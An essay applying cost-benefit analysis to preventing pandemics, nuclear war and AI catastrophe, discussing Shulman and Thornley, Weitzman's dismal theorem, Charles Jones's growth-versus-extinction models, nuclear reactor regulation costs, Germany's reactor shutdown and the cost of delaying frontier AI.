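Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction mainly because of the enormous number of people who might otherwise live in the future, a view known as longtermism. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments don't need that argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion over ten years. Their cautious version goes as follows:

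1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9.
2. If the package cuts the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the transport department used in 2021, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
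4. The benefit might not arrive for ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost, with the department's main 2021 figure, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic.

The case depends on how much the package would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Their argument about pandemics is stronger because they can draw on history. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Spending $32 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8%, even if no pandemic were ever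 worse than Covid.

Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion would go to AI, for research on safety and governance. By their cautious method, this would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. That is a good argument for funding research, but it is little help in judging a licence or a ban. Research costs only what the government spends on it, whereas a strict rule may also deprive people of useful technology.

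They also warn against basing policy on the value of future generations. A government that took that value seriously enough would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and people would vote that government out.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that for some catastrophes this kind of calculation has no finite answer. His "dismal theorem", published in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, combines two ideas. The first is that when data are scarce, people can't rule out extreme outcomes, so the estimated chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. The second is that an extra dollar is worth much more to people who have almost nothing left.

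Suppose someone is deciding whether to set aside a dollar for use after a disaster (the chances are invented):

| Fall in income | Chance | Value of a dollar then, compared with now | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1 in 100 | 100 times | 1 |
| Hundredfold | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times | 10 |
| Thousandfold | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 times | 100 |

Each further row would add ten times as much as the one before, so the total has no limit. Society should then give up almost anything today to protect itself against the worst case. If the chances instead fell by a factor of 1,000 from row to row, the rows would add 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would stay small.

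William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and the value of a dollar, and that under those assumptions society would pay almost without limit to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the value of an extra dollar can't keep rising forever. If that value has a limit, the answer is no longer infinite, and a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. A country also can't spend nearly all its income on preventing an AI disaster and then do the same for pandemics and asteroids.

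The loss from extinction has a ceiling of this kind if we count only the value of the lives of people now alive. Weitzman accepted that a ceiling makes the answer finite, but thought the answer would then depend heavily on where the ceiling was set. His argument is still a reason not to rely on the most likely outcome alone, because most of the expected harm from a poorly understood technology may come from outcomes for which there is hardly any evidence.

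### How much extinction risk would growth be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when the benefits of AI would justify a risk of extinction. In his model, AI either kills everyone or raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose a year of life at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units. Doubling consumption adds half a unit, doubling it again adds a quarter, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. Even unlimited wealth could then raise the value of a year only from 6 to 7, so people would be foolish to risk much of the 6 to get it. If every doubling added the same amount, there would be no such limit and a much bigger gamble would make sense. Jones calculated the highest acceptable chance of extinction:

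| Value of each doubling of consumption | If AI only raises growth | If AI also doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In this scenario, AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives make a huge difference to how much risk people would accept, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life, and years of life don't lose their value as people get richer.

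These percentages don't show that we should go ahead now, because the model only compares using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if more safety work could lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends the model, allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Even if accepting a 20% risk were better than never having AI, for instance, that would be a poor reason to skip a ten-year pause that could cut the risk to 2%.

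Jones has also estimated how much to spend on making AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit deaths from Covid, which killed about 0.3% of the population. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of output every year is justified in most scenarios. In the central case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

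The central case fails a simple check. Spread over ten years, $100,000 per person is about 12% of output a year, so spending 15.8% would be too much even if it removed the whole risk, and here it removes only a third. The model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit.

A smaller programme is easier to defend. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk but 85% of a 0.1% risk, and an 85% reduction would be hard for any safety programme to achieve. Even Jones, whose accounting is more generous, finds that optimal spending falls to zero at a risk of about 0.1%, unless the money reduces risk more effectively than the central case assumes.

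### Why American reactors became so expensive

Opponents of licensing often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators made unaffordable. Its costs did rise. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that American reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. The cost figures exclude interest, which made the delays more expensive. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978.

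The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that tighter regulation had roughly quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant. He particularly blamed rules that changed during construction, because crews had to tear out and rebuild finished work while the owner paid interest on a plant that wasn't yet earning money.

More recent work attributes less of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke these costs down item by item. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

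The costs of regulation and poor management are hard to separate in such figures. If a regulator demands paperwork for every weld, the builder hires supervisors to produce it, and their pay is counted as labour. So Eash-Gates and colleagues' breakdown may understate the effect of regulation, while Cohen's estimate of that effect probably includes some costs of ordinary mismanagement.

Other projects suggest that licensing alone doesn't make reactors unaffordable. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but Lovering and colleagues found that its construction costs fell as builders repeated similar designs. Critics pointed out that the Korean figures came from the industry and hadn't been independently audited. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and opened about seven years late. Their builders had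 started work with an incomplete design, and the main contractor went bankrupt during construction.

AI regulation could easily repeat the problem of changing rules, because the tests will have to change as the science improves. A developer can at least rerun a failed test much more cheaply than a builder can replace a reactor's pipes. But a new requirement about how the model was trained might force the developer to repeat an expensive training run.

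### What replaced Germany's reactors

Strict rules can also cause deaths if people turn to something more dangerous. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how German power plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 version of their study, they estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it from such deaths.

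For the closures to save lives overall, the reactors would have had to cause more than 1,100 expected deaths a year. If a severe accident eventually killed 10,000 people, Germany would have had to expect one about every nine years. It had closed ten reactors by the end of 2017, and the worldwide record of three meltdown accidents in 20,000 reactor-years suggests that ten reactors would have one about every 670 years. This comparison leaves out evacuations and contaminated land, which caused much of the damage at Fukushima, but that damage would have to be extraordinary to close a gap of more than 70 times.

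Germany shut down working reactors, which is more like a ban than a strict licence. A country can also survive even the worst reactor accident, unlike the disasters that supporters of an AI ban fear.

### What delaying AI would cost

German officials could have known what would replace nuclear power, because the coal plants already existed and researchers had studied their smoke for decades. Nobody knows what people would lose if a government delayed the next frontier models for a year, though they could keep using the current ones.

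The table below shows results for three guesses. The calculations include only Americans, with each life valued at $14.2 million and the country's output assumed to be $30 trillion a year. The last column shows the minimum risk of everyone dying that would justify the delay, if the extra safety work halves that risk.

| What AI would otherwise do | Cost of a one-year delay | Reduction in risk needed | Starting risk needed |
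|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1% to output, gradually over ten years | $300 billion | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Prevent a tenth of all deaths | $4.3 trillion (300,000 lives) | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 570 |
| Raise growth from 2% to 10% a year | $38 trillion over ten years | 1 in 126 | 1 in 63 |

The first row is close to what the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024, when AI was much less capable. The last row uses the growth rates from *The A.I. Dilemma*. It overstates the loss because it treats a dollar as equally valuable no matter how rich people become.

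If Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is right, a year's delay that halved the risk would be worth far more than it cost in every row. If the risk is one in a million, the delay wouldn't be worth it in any row. For people who put the risk at around 1 in 1,000, the answer depends on how much good they expect AI to do, and they could reasonably disagree. Current methods can't measure AI risks nearly as small as these thresholds.

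The benefits and dangers of AI probably rise together. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten human existence in the same circumstances where it would greatly raise living standards. Someone who expects AI to cure a tenth of fatal disease within a few years should therefore hesitate to assume it is too weak to do much harm. People who doubt that the next generation of models will bring much benefit would lose little by waiting for it.

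How long the rules hold AI back matters as much as how strict they are. If they stopped progress for 30 years, as happened with orders for American reactors, the loss in the second row would be nine million lives. To be worthwhile, the rules would have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 2.6 percentage points. A thirty-day review before release, as Demis Hassabis has proposed, would lose about a twelfth as many lives as a year's delay. In the second row, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 14,000. But a review that drew safety staff away from the real danger might not lower the risk at all.
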